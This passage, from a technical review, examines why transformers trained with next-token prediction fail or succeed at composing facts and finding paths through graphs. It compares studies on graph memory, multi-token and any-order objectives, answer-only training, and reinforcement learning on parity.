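Allen-Zhu and Li's network, by contrast, did barely better than guessing when it had to compare people's majors without writing them down. They trained it on the comparisons after the biographies, while Wang and colleagues mixed comparisons with atomic facts from the start and trained for much longer. The tasks also differ in other ways, so these results don't show which difference matters.

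In a harder version, the training data omitted the reserved entities' values and included only some of their comparisons with other entities. The network then had to compare two reserved entities. If Anya is older than someone aged 29 and younger than someone aged 31, she must be 30, but working this out takes several facts that are not in the question. A trained network answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, compared with a third for guessing. Wang and colleagues found that it had inferred most of the missing values, although it was never trained to output them. A network can therefore store more than the separate facts it was given, at least when the facts fit a simple order.

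### Paths that training never joins

A path through a graph is a longer composition in which each arrow is one fact. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through one fixed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. These transformers have to memorise the graph, unlike networks that search a new graph in each prompt. Each training example gives a start, a target and a valid path between them. In the tests, the network receives a new pair of start and target nodes and has to write a path.

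Two tables are enough to solve this task. One lists the arrows, and the other records which nodes can reach each target. At every step, the solver picks a node that has an arrow from the current node and can reach the target. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can store both tables if its vectors are about as long as the number of nodes. They then ask what gradient descent puts into the tables, using a simplified one-layer network in which the probability of the next node *k* depends on the current node *i* and the target *j*:

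$$P(k \mid i, j) = \frac{\exp(M_{ik} + V_{jk})}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(M_{i\ell} + V_{j\ell})}$$

The entries of *M* should come to represent arrows, and those of *V* should represent which nodes lead to which targets. Let *N<sub>ijk</sub>* be the number of times that *k* follows *i* on a training path to *j*, and let *N<sub>ij</sub>* be the sum of these counts over all *k*. The gradient of the loss is

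$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{jk}} = -\sum_i N_{ijk} + \sum_i N_{ij}\, P(k \mid i, j)$$

If *k* never follows another node on a path to *j*, the first sum is zero. The gradient is then positive as long as training includes some path to *j*, so gradient descent keeps lowering *V<sub>jk</sub>*, even if *k* leads to *j* in the graph. The same reasoning applies to arrows that never appear in training.

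A small graph shows the consequence. Suppose that training contains three paths:

- from A to C: A → B → C
- from B to E: B → C → E
- from A to Y: A → X → Y

Together, these paths show how to get from A to E through B and C. At A, the network should choose B over X. But B is the start of the training path to E and never follows another node on it, so training lowers the entry that links B to E, just as it does for X. The network has learned both arrows out of A but has learned nothing that favours B. It may even jump straight to C, which has a high score for the target E, although there is no arrow from A to C.

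The trained networks behaved much as this analysis predicts. Wang, Shen and colleagues extracted a counterpart of *V* from one-layer networks for graphs of 100 and 200 nodes. Its entries were high for reachable pairs shown in training, but its entries for other reachable pairs were almost the same as those for unreachable pairs. In most settings, accuracy was also much lower when the network had to join several training paths, as in the example. Networks with six layers and six heads had the same difficulty.

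The paper also tested the method on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark in which a program rearranges coloured blocks. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on its graph of 73 arrangements. None of the test problems required joining several training paths in this way, so the benchmark did not test this weakness.

Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the next-token loss together with the training data. They argue that learning unobserved connections would raise the training loss, because the best predictor reproduces the frequencies in the data. But the three training paths never include a step from A towards E, so a prediction for that step has no direct effect on the loss. Learning the connection would raise the simplified network's loss somewhat, because that network uses the same entries of *V* at every current node, but it need not raise a larger network's loss. It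 is safer to conclude that joining the paths would not lower the loss than to conclude that it would raise it.

They suggest adding training paths that show more of the connections, changing the objective, or changing the architecture. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a change to the objective on the same kind of path task.

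### A path-star graph stored in the weights

A different experiment on a memorised graph had the opposite result. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) used path-star graphs, the same kind on which small decoders had guessed when the graph was in the prompt. In this experiment, all the examples come from one very large graph. The network memorises the graph's arrows from separate training examples, then receives only the node at the end of an arm and has to write the path from the centre to that node.

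Training included paths for 75% of the arms, and the tests used the rest. The arms share only the centre node, so the training paths contain no other part of a test path. The arrows of a test arm appeared in training only one at a time. Decoders trained from scratch still wrote many of the unseen paths correctly for arms of six to ten steps.

The difficult prediction is again the first node after the centre, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict only that node, along with the separate arrows. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on unseen arms was as high as 100%. A graph of that size with arms of ten steps has about 5,000 arms, so guessing would almost never be right. Mamba, the recurrent network that had also failed on the original task, succeeded too.

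For large graphs, training had to include each arrow in both directions. To find the right arm, the network has to connect the end node with nodes that come before it, and the reversal curse would make this hard if it had learned the arrows only forwards. The paths appeared only in the forward direction. Pause tokens, which are dummy tokens that give the network more computation before it answers, also made the results more stable.

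This success is surprising because, as in the original task, the network seems to need to learn a chain of up to ten lookups without any practice at shorter ones.

### Associative and geometric memory

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the network avoids the chain of lookups by storing the graph in a different way. The usual picture of stored facts is associative memory. Each node *u* has a vector Φ(*u*), and the vectors of different nodes are almost at right angles to one another, so they reveal nothing about the graph. A separate matrix records the edges:

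$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(u,v)\in E} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^{\top}$$

Here, *f*(*u*)[*v*] is the score that the network gives to *v* as the next token after *u*, and *E* is the set of edges. If the vectors have length 1 and are exactly at right angles, the score is 1 for an edge and 0 for any other pair. The end of an arm therefore scores 0 with the first node of every arm, including its own. To identify the first node of the same arm, the network has to apply the matrix repeatedly, once for each step along the arm.

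In geometric memory, the node vectors themselves represent the graph, and the score is simply their dot product:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

Nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors, even if no edge joins them. If the vectors of all the nodes on an arm point in roughly the same direction, the network can find the first node in one step by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the end node's.

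Such vectors can come from edges alone. Take two separate lines of three nodes, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, with edges in both directions. The left matrix below records the edges of the first line. The right matrix is what remains after keeping only the most positive eigenvalue of each line, √2, with its eigenvector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \\ 0.50 & 0.71 & 0.50 \\ 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

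Node 1 now scores 0.35 with node 3, although no edge joins them, and still scores 0 with every node on the other line. The approximation loses detail about individual edges but better captures which nodes belong together. The largest eigenvalues have this effect because their eigenvectors dominate the higher powers of the edge matrix, and its *ℓ*th power counts routes of *ℓ* steps.

The trained networks do have vectors of this kind. On the large path-star graphs, the vectors for the end and the first node of the same arm were more similar than those from different arms. The pattern was present even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network on separate edges without any paths. After they fine-tuned that network to predict first nodes, it did well on unseen arms. When they froze the node vectors so that no geometry could form, networks failed to learn the task. This failure is stronger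 evidence than the similarity alone, because it suggests the network needs the geometry.

### Why the geometry is unexplained

A network that stores every edge in an associative matrix also fits the edge data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four reasons why training might favour a geometric representation instead and found evidence against each.

The geometry appears even without path training, although the need to find paths might encourage it. The network also seems to have enough room for associative storage. Its vectors have about 400 entries, and by an earlier theoretical result, a layer with vectors of that length can store roughly 400<sup>2</sup>, or 160,000, associations. That is more than the roughly 100,000 edges in a graph of 50,000 nodes, counting each direction separately. On small graphs, the same networks could also fit the edges with frozen vectors, and the geometry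 still appeared when weight decay and dropout were switched off.

On small graphs, geometric storage takes about 100 updates to form and associative storage takes only two, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that gradient descent finds geometry more easily. The last possible explanation is that geometry needs less storage, as composing does in the account by Wang, Yue and colleagues. A path-star graph has almost as many nodes as edges, so storing a vector for each node saves little over storing a list of edges. This estimate is informal, and associative memory can still be up to twice as complex when the network stores edges in both directions and uses the same vectors for input and output. A mild preference for simpler solutions could therefore still play a part in the large graphs, which needed edges in both directions.

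For a more definite account, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a much simpler network that has only node vectors and scores pairs by their dot product. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. Trained only on edges with the next-token loss, it converged to a few leading eigenvectors of the graph without regularisation, even though its vectors had more entries than the graph had nodes. But the network cannot store facts associatively in the usual way, so its behaviour does not explain why a transformer would store them geometrically instead. The researchers conjecture that transformers have the same geometric tendency, weakened by some associative storage, and leave open what determines which kind of storage a transformer uses.

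Their analysis does suggest a new reason why identity statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", might help a network combine facts. In the small example, node 2 scores 0.71 with itself, more than with either neighbour. If training never includes a node followed by itself, the network has to lower each node's score with itself, which it can do by adding directions in which neighbours lie far apart. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added an edge from each node to itself, these directions usually disappeared.

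### Grids and separate chains

If networks store graphs as geometry, they should learn some graphs more easily than others. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, tested this with a simpler task than writing out a path. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch, each on one fixed graph, to label pairs of nodes "Y" if a path led from the first to the second and "N" if not. The loss was only on the label, and the test used pairs left out of training.

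In the grid graphs, every node has coordinates, and arrows lead to the next node along each axis. A path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases, so (2, 3) leads to (4, 3) but not to (1, 5). The other graphs are sets of separate chains. Networks learned two-dimensional grids of 100 nodes almost perfectly, and wider networks did better. On ten chains with 100 nodes in total, accuracy stayed near 80%, and extra width did not help.

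But networks can learn separate chains if the chains are long enough. The table compares the approximate test accuracies with the number of connected pairs in each graph, which can be calculated from the graph's shape.

| Graph | Nodes | Connected pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chains of 5 | 50 | 100 | about 60% |
| Ten chains of 10 | 100 | 450 | about 80% |
| Five chains of 20 | 100 | 950 | close to 100% |
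| Ten chains of 20 | 200 | 1,900 | close to 100% |
| Grid of 10 by 10 | 100 | 2,925 | close to 100% |

The 80% accuracy may not reflect any learning. The procedure in the paper's appendix leaves five in six test pairs unconnected, so a network that always output "N" would score 83%.

Roy and Saparov suggest that grids are easier because a few coordinates per node determine which nodes are connected, while separate chains do not fit into so few dimensions. Under their definition, however, several chains need only two dimensions, no more than the grids in the main comparison. If each chain has fewer than 100 nodes, node *i* of chain *c* can have the coordinates (100*c* + *i*, −100*c* + *i*). Moving along a chain then raises both coordinates, while moving to another chain raises one and lowers the other.

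The amount of data is a simpler explanation. With the same number of nodes, the grid has more than six times as many connected pairs as ten chains, and accuracy on chains rises with the number of such pairs. Roy and Saparov also attribute the improvement on longer chains to the additional examples. Comparing grids and chains with equal numbers of connected pairs would show whether the shape of the graph also matters.

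### What could reconcile the results

Wang, Yue and colleagues treated their reserved facts much as Noroozizadeh and colleagues treated their test arms. In both studies, the network saw each fact alone in training and then had to combine facts that no training example combined. Both used decoders and cross-entropy training, but the network failed with two facts in the first study and succeeded with up to ten in the second.

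One likely reason is that similarity is enough to answer the path-star question but not the two-step question about random facts. In the path-star task, the correct first node is the one closest to the end of the arm. In the random facts, each entity has up to 400 others two steps away, and the answer depends on which two relations are in the question. Anya's closeness to 1971 does not identify it as her husband's year of birth. The network needs the particular fact about Boris in its upper layers, and sharing weights between layers makes it available there without relying on geometry.

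The failure in *ALPINE* is harder to explain. In its proof, each node has a fixed vector at right angles to all the others, which rules out geometric memory. But the networks in its main experiments could learn their vectors and still failed to join paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect those networks failed because they were trained only on paths, while their own networks also memorised individual edges.

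The direction of the arrows may also matter. A dot product is the same in both directions, so by itself it cannot distinguish a node that leads to the target from one that comes after it. This is not a problem on a path-star graph, because every path runs outwards from the centre. In a directed graph with many branches, the network would also need to store some kind of order, as the grid coordinates do.

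None of these studies tested the explanations against one another. Adding separate edges in both directions to the *ALPINE* training data, while keeping the same graphs, network and loss, would directly test the role of edges. If the networks then joined paths, the original failure would have depended on the data. If they still failed, the shape of the graph would become a more likely cause, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues have shown success only on path-star graphs and a few related trees.

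## Changing the objective while the data stay the same

Many of the repairs so far kept the next-token objective and changed the training text. Other researchers have kept the examples and changed what the network has to predict from them. If this fixes a failure, it shows that the old objective mattered for that data, but next-token training on different data might have fixed the failure too.

The path-star task shows how easy it is to overlook a fix that changes the data. Hu and colleagues designed the Belief State Transformer, a new network and objective, partly because ordinary decoders failed on this task. They had also tried ordinary training with varied goals, without success. Frydenlund later made that approach work under different settings.

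A new objective often also requires changes to the network, such as adding output layers, adding a second encoder or removing the causal mask. A fair comparison has to keep the network the same or test separately whether these changes affect the results.

In the twelve-arm example, the start is 29, the goal is 2 and the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The table shows what each objective requires of the network near the beginning of the answer, after it has read the graph and the question.

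| Objective | Answer nodes supplied | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 29 | 12 |
| Two-token | 29 | 12 and 6, through separate outputs |
| Bag of words | 29 | 12, 6, 59 and 2, in no order |
| Ranking | 29 | 12 above 6, 6 above 59, 59 above 2, and all four above other nodes |
| Belief state | 29 from the beginning, and 59, 2 from the end | 12 and 6 |
| Any order | for example, 29 and 6 | 12, 59 and 2 |

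### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the network predicts the next *k* tokens from the same true earlier tokens. It has *k* output layers, called heads, on top of a shared set of transformer layers. With *p<sub>m</sub>* for the probabilities from head *m*, the loss is

$$L^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

With *k* = 1, this is the next-token loss. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared different values of *k* on the same data. The networks generated one token at a time from the first head, so any difference in accuracy came from training.

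On path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy under next-token training stayed at 50%, regardless of the number of training examples or parameters. With one extra prediction (*k* = 2) and half a million examples, a network of 16 million parameters solved every test graph, even though training still supplied the true earlier nodes.

Frydenlund's explanation for his data repairs also fits this result. After 29 and 12, the second head must predict 59. The network cannot find 59 by following a single arrow from 12, but it can by looking back one step from the goal. Training the second head therefore gives the network practice at short backward searches, which are normally unnecessary because the network is given the true earlier nodes.

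Huang and colleagues then asked whether multi-token prediction helps only by making the shortcut less useful. They replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

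These experiments vary both the objective and the data. On star graphs, next-token training failed, but training with a different objective succeeded. Next-token training did better on trees than on star graphs, although this comparison is less controlled because the test problems changed along with the training problems. Trees also provide shorter searches, since after each correct node the next decision is one step closer to the goal.

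Huang and colleagues tried two other tasks. In Countdown, the network has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
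|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large. The gain on Countdown is small and, with three runs behind each figure, somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues did not look for a way to improve performance on either task by changing the data.

### How the second prediction guides the first layer

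Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two arms of three nodes. In one of their examples, the input is

3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, 0 3

The first four pairs are arrows, and the last pair gives the goal, 0, followed by the start, 3. The answer is 3, 6, 0, so the difficult prediction is 6. Two layers are enough to find it:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The final position, which holds the start, receives the goal, 0. The position of the 0 in "6 0" receives 6.
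2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the earlier 0 in the list of arrows and reads the 6 stored there.

In their model, the second head reads the output of the first layer directly. From the final position, it has to predict the goal, which is the last node of the answer. Since the goal is always one position back, this loss trains the first layer to copy the preceding token. The second layer then only has to learn to match identical tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that training in these two stages leads to the solution above.

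With the next-token loss alone, the first layer receives gradient only through the second layer, which at first averages over all positions. The answer, 6, occurs among the arrows but never immediately before the final token. The gradient therefore moves attention away from the preceding token and towards the list of arrows. The same network could represent the solution, but training initially moves it away from that solution.

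This proof depends on the data as well as the objective. If the question gave the start first and the goal last, the second head could read the goal from its own position, so its loss would no longer train the first layer to copy the preceding token. The proof also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that some of the weights are fixed in advance. As evidence that the mechanism is more general, Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

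### Losses over the rest of the answer

Frydenlund tried losses that cover all the remaining nodes of the path. With a bag-of-words loss, the target spreads probability evenly over them. In the twelve-arm example, after 29, the network should give a probability of 1/4 to each of 12, 6, 59 and 2.

This loss falls with each node of the correct arm that the network finds. Suppose the network gives probability 1/4 to each node it has found and spreads the rest evenly over the nodes it cannot rule out. It can read node 2 from the question, which gives a loss of 3.45 nats. Finding 59 lowers the loss to 2.95, finding 6 lowers it to 2.34, and finding 12 lowers it to the minimum of 1.39. With the next-token loss, a network that guesses among the twelve neighbours of 29 stays at 2.48 nats on the first node until it has completed all three lookups.

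A bag has no order, so Frydenlund also tried giving nearer nodes more weight. This worked less well than a third loss, which ranks the nodes. Let σ<sub>*i*</sub>[*j*] be the score that the network gives to the *j*th node of the path when it predicts the *i*th. For a path of *M* nodes, the ranking loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=i}^{M}\sum_{k=j+1}^{M}\max\big(0,\;1-(\sigma_i[j]-\sigma_i[k])\big)$$

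Each term in the ranking loss is zero once the earlier node scores at least one point more than the later one. Another term requires the nodes of the correct arm to score above all others, and Frydenlund found this term crucial in early experiments. The ranking loss performed best of the three. He suspects that decreasing weights did poorly because they made the loss on distant nodes too small to matter, and that a ranking avoids this because it sets the order without shrinking those nodes' contribution.

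The Belief State Transformer gets similar practice from the end of the text. One encoder reads a prefix from left to right, and another reads a suffix from right to left. The network then predicts the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix:

$$-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\,x_{t+k:T})\;-\;\log p(x_{t+k-1}\mid x_{1:t},\,x_{t+k:T})$$

When the suffix is 2, the network has to find 59, which takes one lookup. When the suffix is 59 and 2, it has to find 6. Training covers many combinations of prefix and suffix, so it includes short searches even when every graph has the same shape. But the second encoder also changes the architecture, so success on path-star graphs does not isolate the effect of the loss.

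These objectives can make next-token prediction worse. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested the Belief State Transformer and two forms of multi-token prediction on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and all three significantly worsened next-token prediction. The paper suggests that multi-token losses may lead a network to store information useful only for the next few tokens. Its method instead trains the network to predict its next internal vector.

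### Predicting tokens in any order

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed another failure, the reversal curse, partly to the training objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Factorization Curse*, calling it an inherent failure of next-token prediction.

Their argument is that the chain rule works in any order, while the next-token loss trains a network only on the left-to-right factors. A network can predict these perfectly and still do badly in any other order. Kitouni and colleagues therefore average the loss over random orders σ of all *D* tokens:

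$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p\big(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)$$

For each example, the program draws a fraction uniformly from 0 to 1, hides that fraction of the tokens, and trains the network to fill them in. Kitouni and colleagues point out that this is a kind of discrete diffusion model, which can generate text by starting from blanks and gradually filling them in. Their experiments therefore also compare diffusion-style training with next-token training.

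One experiment used pairs of keys and values, each made of several tokens. The networks trained on all the pairs and on some of the questions about them. Another experiment used biographies of 10,000 invented people, in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, and tested whether a network could name a person from their birth date. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Training | Value from key | Key from value | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
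|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Next-token, with reversed copies of the text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Random order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

The score of 68% understates the network's performance, because some people share a birth date. If the program drew from the same 67,200 dates as Allen-Zhu and Li, even a perfect network would name the right person only about 93% of the time.

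Training with a fixed fraction of the tokens hidden worked badly in both directions, with 21% and 22% on the key-value task. A name often has more tokens than this training hides at once, so part of it usually stays visible as a clue. The network also has to write whole answers at test time, although it trained with most of the text visible.

The random-order network learned the names long after the dates. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the useful combination of hidden and visible tokens may be rare. If a name and a date have three tokens each, masking a random fraction of the tokens hides the whole name and leaves the whole date visible in only one example in 140.

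The networks for the different objectives had different architectures, but Kitouni and colleagues also ran every objective on the random-order network's architecture and got consistent results. This is good evidence that the objective mattered for these data. It agrees with the result of Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose network learned to reverse held-out facts by filling in hidden words.

The claim of an inherent failure is still too strong. The reversed copies in the table did not help because they reversed the order of all the tokens, so the network was never trained to write a name in its normal order after the date. Next-token training solved the retrieval task when the copies swapped the key and value but kept the tokens within each in order.

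Reversed text can also cause errors. In another task, facts linked three entities in a chain from A to B to C, and the network had to name the entity before or after B. When trained with unmarked reversed copies, it answered about half of the questions correctly, and 44% of its answers confused the two directions. Once the program put marker tokens around the reversed copies, the network answered every question correctly.

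### Training on the answer alone

The any-order and multi-token losses add predictions to each example, while training only on the answer removes some. Training the network to predict the question as well helps, even though the question is often partly random.

Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, compared the two objectives. For a text of *T* tokens whose last token is the answer, the losses are

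$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t) \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(x_T\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{T-1})$$

In one study, researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture (about 125 million parameters) from scratch on PrOntoQA, a synthetic dataset. Each problem consists of a set of facts and a statement to be judged true or false by combining several of them. The network trained only to predict the answer learned quickly but stopped improving at about 80% accuracy, while the one trained to predict every next token learned more slowly but reached 100%.

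In another version, the training set always paired a question such as "Is Lily shy?" with the same answer, while the test supplied facts that required the opposite answer. The answer-only network was almost perfect at first, but its accuracy fell as it began to memorise which answer went with which question. The next-token network stayed near 100% for much longer. On questions absent from training that took one step of inference, the answer-only network scored about 70% and the next-token network nearly 100%. Both networks struggled when the problem took two steps.

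A more controlled test used four operations on numbers: A adds 5, B adds 1, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 8. Each training example applied two operations in a row. C followed by D was deliberately given a wrong result, subtracting 6 instead of 10, and D followed by C was left out of the training examples. A network that had learned the separate operations would subtract 10 for the omitted pair, while one misled by the exception would not. The answer-only networks tended towards the wrong rule, and the next-token networks towards the right one, especially when they had more layers.

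Lin, Zhang and Xu attribute the advantage of next-token training to noise. Trying to predict the question's unpredictable tokens disturbs training, which may keep the network from settling on a fragile solution, as other random disturbances do. In an addition task with some wrong answers in the training data, the next-token network memorised the errors more slowly. On the paired operations, small random changes to the weights clearly raised the loss less after next-token training, but the difference was much less clear on the other tasks they tested.

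Besides adding noise to training, the questions in PrOntoQA contain facts and rules in a regular form, and learning to predict them may teach the network to represent the information it needs for the answer. A result from Lin, Zhang and Xu supports this explanation. They trained a network first on everything except the answer and then on the answer alone, and it reached 100%. The noise had stopped by the time the network learned to answer, but whatever it had learned about the text was still available. Noise could still have had a lasting benefit, since the first stage may also have given the weights a better starting point for the second.

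Training on a question made entirely of random bits could separate the two explanations, because such a question contains nothing to learn. If the training still helped, noise would be the better explanation.

Ahuja and colleagues found something similar on grammar, where networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule only when the loss included the input sentence. Next-token training was better in both cases, but this advantage may be limited to training from scratch. When Lin, Zhang and Xu started from a pretrained GPT-2, the model learned PrOntoQA much faster with the answer-only loss.

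### Rare worked steps and a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the objective differently, by training the network on answers it has generated. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* shows how this can help a network learn parity (whether a string of random bits has an odd number of ones) when next-token training alone fails.

Each training example has a long or a short answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the long answer is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which gives the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. The short answer is the final 1. Both end with a stop token. Each step of the long answer depends only on the previous step and one more bit, so it is easy to learn. The short answer depends on all the bits at once, and learning it is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

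With 50 bits, the outcome of next-token training depended on the share *p* of long answers. The network quickly learned to write long, correct answers when *p* was 0.75, but when *p* was 0.25 its accuracy was still at chance after about 13 million examples, at least when it always picked the most probable token.

But the network had learned the long procedure. When the program sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the network wrote a long answer a quarter of the time, as in the training data, and these answers were correct. Its short answers were guesses. Overall accuracy was therefore

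$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5% for *p* = 0.25.

The most probable tokens hide this ability. A long answer always starts with the first bit, and a guessed short answer matches it half the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token, with a probability of (1 + *p*)/2. After that token, the two options are:

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p} \qquad\qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

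Continuing is more probable than stopping only if *p* is greater than 1/3. When *p* is 0.25, the probability of continuing is 40% and the probability of stopping is 60%, so the network repeats the first bit and stops. In the experiments, accuracy jumped at about the same threshold.

Part of the failure therefore comes from how the program generates answers. If the network's short answers are guesses that are right half the time, a majority vote over 101 sampled answers would be right more than 99% of the time without further training.

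The paper's remedy was to continue training with a reward for correct answers. The simplest of its three methods, STaR, has the network generate answers, discards the wrong ones and applies the next-token loss to the rest. Out of 100 answers at *p* = 0.25, about 25 are long and correct, and about 37.5 are short and correct by luck. Long answers therefore make up 40% of what remains, which is already above the threshold. In general, one round changes the share to

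$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round of this doubles the odds of a long answer. If only 5% of the original answers are long, the share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and then 45.7%, so four rounds are enough. With all three methods, accuracy on 50 bits rose rapidly from chance to 100% in most settings, and the answers grew from one token to 50. The paper proves a version of this result for a simpler model of linear predictors, provided long answers are not exponentially rare.

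The reward works only if the network has already learned the long procedure. When reinforcement learning began too early, the answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct. The same limit appeared when GPT-2 networks were trained from scratch to multiply numbers. With five-digit numbers and worked steps in a quarter of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and steps in a tenth of the examples, the network did not learn the long procedure from next-token training in any of three runs, so the reward had nothing to strengthen.

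This experiment does not cleanly separate the objective from the data. STaR uses the next-token loss throughout, and the reward serves only to select the texts the network trains on. Raising the share of long answers in the original data fixes the same failure without any reward. With 11 or 12 bits, some networks also eventually learned to give correct short answers from the original data through next-token training alone, though the number of examples this took grew steeply with the number of bits.

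### Whether next-token training is a trap

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token pretraining teaches a model to exploit correlations between tokens, and that this can limit its reasoning in a way that later reinforcement learning cannot overcome. They propose training models with rewards from the start, beginning with synthetic tasks that have a small vocabulary.

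Han and colleagues took their inspiration from the game of Go. AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random play and became stronger. AlphaZero also differed in other ways, so they ran a more controlled comparison on a small board. The agent trained only with rewards won 66% or 92% of its games against agents that had first imitated experts.

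The difference between these two figures comes from a penalty for moving away from the imitated play. The agent won 66% of the time against opponents with a weak penalty and 92% against those with a strong one. Han and colleagues chose the penalty because developers often use one with language models, and they accept that without it and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could become equally good. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can preserve the limits of earlier training, which is a weaker result than showing that agents cannot overcome those limits.

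They also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise perpendicular vectors. The original model scored 89% on the test. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%, but training on bare answers and then using reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%. The model had learned to answer immediately, so it no longer wrote the intermediate steps that a reward could strengthen. Since the more successful model had also started from next-token pretraining, this result is better evidence about the effect of training on answers without steps than about the effect of the next-token objective.

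The parity experiment supports the same distinction. If every training answer were short, the network would have no long procedure for a reward to amplify, much as Han and colleagues fear. But when a modest share of the answers included steps, next-token training gave the network a long procedure that reinforcement learning could amplify. Starting with rewards alone would be much harder, because a random sequence of 50 bits matches the correct steps with probability 2<sup>−50</sup>. A reward for only the final bit is easier to get, but random guesses get it half the time whether or not their steps are right.

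The curriculum that Han and colleagues propose might avoid this problem. With two bits, a random pair of steps is correct a quarter of the time, so a network could start with two-bit strings and move on to longer ones. They did not train a language model this way, so their evidence does not show whether such a model would reason better than one that first learned from text with worked steps.

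## What proofs say about which data lead to an algorithm

An experiment shows what one kind of network learned from one kind of data at the sizes tested. A proof can cover every size, but usually only for a simplified network. Proofs also answer different questions. Some address whether a task is representable, meaning that some setting of the weights solves it. Others address whether it is learnable, meaning that training finds such weights with a reasonable amount of data and computation. A proof can also show which rule training leads to when several fit the training data about equally well.

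Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Frydenlund proved that a decoder can represent a solution to the path-star task, but his decoders failed to learn one until he changed the data. Changing the data cannot make a task representable, so every fix that left the network and the test unchanged must have worked by affecting learnability or preference.

### Two chains and two cliques

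Ye and colleagues (a different group from the one behind iGSM) trained transformers to find which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. The input is the adjacency matrix *A*, which has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and for every node paired with itself. The network outputs a score for each pair, and a positive score means a path joins the two nodes. A graph counts as solved only if every pair is right.

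The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible link was present with probability 0.08. After training on a billion of them, a two-layer transformer was nearly perfect on new random graphs. It scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. It also scored close to zero on two separate cliques of ten, even though every node in a clique is linked to all the others, so no path needs more than one link. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers helped.

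The network reads the whole graph without a causal mask and scores all the pairs at once, so its training involves neither next-token prediction nor teacher forcing. The study can still show how the data determine which rule the network learns when the objective is fixed.

### Each layer triples the reach

For their proofs, Ye and colleagues used a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer. It has no feed-forward step, and each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them. If the rows of *h* are the vectors of the *n* nodes and *W* contains the layer's weights, the attention step is

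$$\mathrm{Attn}(h; W) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h W h^{\top}\big)\,h$$

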